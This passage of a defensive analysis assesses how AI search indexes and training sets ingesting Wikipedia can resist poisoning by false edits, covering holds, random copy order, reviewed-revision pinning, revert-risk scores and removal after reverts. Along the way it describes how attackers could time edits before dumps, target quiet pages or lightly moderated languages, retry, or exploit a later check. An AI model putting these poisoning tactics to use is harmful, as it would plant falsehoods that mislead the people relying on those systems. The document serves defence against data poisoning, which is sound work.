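Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a different arrangement for AI indexes that take in new text continuously. New items are searchable immediately, but the index hides any that a checking program has not approved by a deadline. When the checks fell behind, the deadline reduced the median number of times that searches returned planted items from 34 to 7.

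This works for automatic checks that take seconds. On a wiki, editors do the checking, and they may take hours. An item that was searchable from the start would be exposed in its first few minutes, before half of the eventual reverts had happened. It is safer to hide a new wiki revision until the wait is over.

### Copying pages in random order

Carlini and colleagues also suggest that Wikimedia copy articles in random order. Nobody could then predict when the dump would reach a given page, and only text that stayed up for the whole run would be certain to get in. They calculate that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles:

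share protected = 1 − (average time to revert) / (length of the run) = 1 − 2.5/24

If a false sentence is live for 2.5 of the 24 hours, there is about a 10% chance that the dump copies the page during that time.

The average of 2.5 hours is too low. The same revert curve implies at least 2.6 hours, even counting only the first 24 hours after each edit, so the protection is at most about 89%. If the curve falls smoothly between the published points, the average is about 3.6 hours and the protection about 85%.

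An edit made just as the run starts would thus have about a 15% chance of capture, roughly half the 32% for an edit made an hour before a predictable copy. For the ten invented edits, a random order lowers the figure from 50% to 26%.

Carlini and colleagues' defence leaves 10.5% of articles unprotected, more than the 6.5% they estimate for dumps with no defence, but the two figures measure different things. The 6.5% is a lower bound, for which they count every edit of uncertain timing as a failure. For the 10.5%, they assume that every edit is in place when the run begins.

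Random order hides the hour at which a page will be copied but not the day, so it helps least against text that lasts for days. Between 60% and 70% of Magnus's plausible claims would still be live when a 24-hour run reached the page. Spreading the run over a week would lower the chance of capturing an ordinary reverted edit from about 15% to 8%, again assuming the curve keeps falling at the same rate.

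If Wikimedia already held every page for a day, randomizing the order as well would lower a well-timed edit's chance of capture only from about 10% to 9%. Random order is mainly useful when an operator cannot wait or has no way to apply later reverts.

### Pinning only reviewed revisions

Some wikis already review revisions using FlaggedRevs, an extension to Wikipedia's software that shows readers the latest revision a trusted user has approved, rather than the newest one. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 Wikipedia editions that had adopted FlaggedRevs and found it very effective at keeping low-quality edits from ever becoming visible. The harm that critics had predicted was moderate at most, although some evidence suggested that the system discouraged people without accounts from taking part.

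With this rule, timing matters much less. A false sentence gets into the index if a reviewer misses it, whether someone added it an hour or a month before the copy. But the operator must use the approved revision. Google's information panel once showed text from the Hungarian Wikipedia that no reviewer had approved.

Reviewers check for vandalism and obvious mistakes, and do not necessarily verify each fact. Tran and colleagues did not plant any false claims, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would have approved one of Magnus's. Some approved revisions have had no second reader, because only untrusted users' edits need approval. The software automatically promotes account holders to trusted status once they meet their wiki's thresholds. An operator who wants an independent human check should require the reviewer and the author to be different people.

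The larger problem is that most wikis have no reviewed revisions to pin. FlaggedRevs, the extension that lets editors mark revisions as reviewed, was first adopted by German Wikipedia in 2008 and spread to 25 of more than 300 Wikipedia editions. Enthusiasm at the Wikimedia Foundation and among editors then "waned enormously", according to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024).

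Wikipedia similarly combines review with a hold for new articles. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that Wikipedia asks search engines not to index an article until a volunteer has reviewed it or it is 90 days old. Enterprise's data include this setting, so an AI index could follow the same rule. This would keep out a hoax article during its first weeks, but after 90 days the hoax could enter even if nobody had reviewed it. The rule also wouldn't keep out a false sentence in an old article.

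### Revert-risk scores as a signal to wait

Holding every edit for a day delays many good ones. An operator could instead hold only the edits that look likely to be reverted.

Wikimedia has models that estimate the probability that an edit will be reverted. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one for 47 languages. Language models score the page's title and the text that an editor has added, removed or changed. A final program combines those scores with other information, such as the change in the page's length, to produce the probability. The researchers trained it on edits from the first half of 2022. They left out edits that create new pages, so the 90-day rule for new articles covers a gap in the model.

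Wikimedia Enterprise added a revert-risk score to its article data in May 2024, according to its *API Changelog*, which suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next revision. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make the revert risk predictions datasets available for analysis* (2025) notes that new scores are also available free in a public stream.

An index can have good reason to delay an edit even when the edit's score is too uncertain to justify a revert. The Wikimedia Foundation does not let Automoderator, its automatic reverting tool, act on scores below 0.95, because a mistake would undo someone's work. If an index waits unnecessarily, it only receives the edit late. False alarms are common at lower scores. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an account with 1,632 edits tried to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer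 Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance of a revert.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives test results for many language editions, based on edits from August 2024 onwards. For each edition, engineers chose a threshold at which the model wrongly flagged 15% of the edits that editors had kept. The last column below is a rough calculation of what would happen if an index held flagged edits for a day and accepted the rest immediately.

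| Wikipedia edition | Threshold | Reverted edits that the model flagged | Timed edits captured, one-hour lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% | 11% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 14% |
| Hindi | 0.88 | 57% | 20% |
| Cantonese | 0.86 | 40% | 23% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 25% |

For comparison, holding every edit gives 10% and holding none gives 32%. In German, the operator would get most of the benefit of a full hold while delaying only 18% of edits, but in Malay it would get less than a third. The Lithuanian edition is also small, so a wiki's size alone does not explain the difference.

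The calculation applies the English revert curve to every language and assumes that flagged and unflagged edits last equally long. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the edits a model flags tend to be the ones editors remove fastest, and those it misses are more likely to stay up for hours or days.

A revert-risk model also learns only from what editors noticed. If they left a false date in an article, it appears in the training data as a good edit. The scores can therefore reduce the drawbacks of a hold, but they can't be expected to find the plausible falsehoods that a hold misses. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a similar model for Wikidata, warns that it may work less well in under-represented languages and that open code and data could help people design edits to get past it.

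Other programs check new text as it enters an index, without information from the wiki's editors. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested such checks on coordinated groups of planted documents. The best one found 4.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate material. A program that also monitored which questions retrieved each document found all of them at the same error rate, because hardly any ordinary questions led to the planted documents. This monitoring would be less helpful for a wiki, because a false sentence in an article about a town sits among true ones that many people ask about.

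### Removing a revision after editors undo it

An operator does not have to keep a pinned revision forever. If editors revert it a week later, the index can drop it then.

To do this, the index has to store the page number and revision number with every chunk. The operator then follows the changes to each page. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists three types of event: updates, deletions and visibility changes. Each update includes the new and previous revision numbers and details about the editor. An operator should act on visibility changes too, since administrators hide revisions that contain private information or extremely offensive language, and a pinned copy would otherwise keep that content.

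A revert arrives as an ordinary update rather than a separate event, so the operator has to recognise it from the edit's tags or by comparing the texts. The Wikimedia Foundation planned a "reverted" tag for edits undone with the standard tools.

Once the operator finds a revert, it can hide the affected chunks from searches immediately and delete them later. Xu and colleagues recommend this order because deletion takes longer. They also warn that backups may still contain the hidden text. The operator therefore needs to keep a permanent list of what it has removed and apply it whenever it restores a backup or rebuilds the index.

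Removal can do more than a hold to limit how long planted text stays in an index. The next table assumes that the ten invented edits occur one hour before a monthly copy and that the index drops each bad revision as soon as an editor reverts it.

| Defence | Edits captured | Average time in the index, all ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15 days |
| One-day hold | 20% | 6 days |
| Removal after a revert | 50% | 25 hours |
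| Both | 20% | 19 hours |

Adding the hold to prompt removal reduces the average only from 25 hours to 19, though it also keeps out three more of the ten edits. For training data, the hold matters more than prompt removal, because a trained model has no entry to delete.

The "reverted" tag can miss revisions that contain bad text. In an example from the Wikimedia Foundation, one person makes an edit, another makes an unrelated edit, and a third then undoes only the first. The software treats the first edit as reverted but not the second. If the first edit added a false sentence, the second person's revision contains it too, but has no "reverted" tag. An operator whose index has pinned that revision therefore has to check the earlier edits as well.

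Tags can also mark good text as bad. In an edit war, a vandal may undo an editor's repair, which is then tagged as reverted. Trokhymovych and colleagues estimate that half of the reverted revisions in edit wars are good-faith attempts to remove vandalism. They excluded these disputes from their training data because a program cannot easily tell the two sides apart. If an index dropped every reverted revision, it could discard the repair and keep the vandalism. Counting only reverts by trusted editors reduces this risk. Wikimedia Enterprise's data help identify trusted editors because they include each editor's account age, edit count and user groups.

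### What still gets through

Rules that rely on reverts can't filter out text that nobody reverts. Stoner's invented championship was on Wikipedia for more than a year, so a one-day or even a six-month hold would have made no difference.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that damage takes longer to detect on some pages than on others, and that someone could choose less active articles or languages with fewer moderators. A 24-hour hold is long for an article that dozens of people watch, but on a page with one reader a day it may give only one person a chance to notice the error. The slower reverts on Hindi election pages showed that language matters too.

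The operator could use longer holds for quiet pages. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies the number of editors watching each page, though some of them may no longer be active. Wikimedia Enterprise also argues that trust in an edit can grow only over several revisions, because even the most trusted editor can't establish it alone. This suggests waiting for a few later edits as well as a number of hours. But later editors may not read the whole article. The editor who fixed a misspelling in John Seigenthaler's false biography left the accusations in place.

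A person whose text is removed can also try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of outlasting a one-day hold, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

In practice the attempts would not be independent. Administrators can block the account or restrict who may edit the page, and editors who have removed a sentence once will recognise it the next time. With a monthly index, five attempts would also take about five months. But if a page is so quiet that the first attempt nearly succeeded, later attempts may have a much better chance than 10%.

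Partial reverts are easier to deal with, even though they may leave no tag and no exact match. An operator could compare the copied page with the live page a day later and keep only the sentences that appear in both. This would remove the false sentence however the editor had deleted it, but it would also remove true sentences that someone had reworded.

The comparison would also create a new way to exploit timing. Someone who knew when the second check took place could delete a true sentence just before it, and the index would drop that sentence even if editors restored it within minutes. Checking at an unpredictable time, or more than once, would make this harder. The operator could also ignore deletions by untrusted editors, but the index would then keep some false sentences that ordinary readers had already removed.
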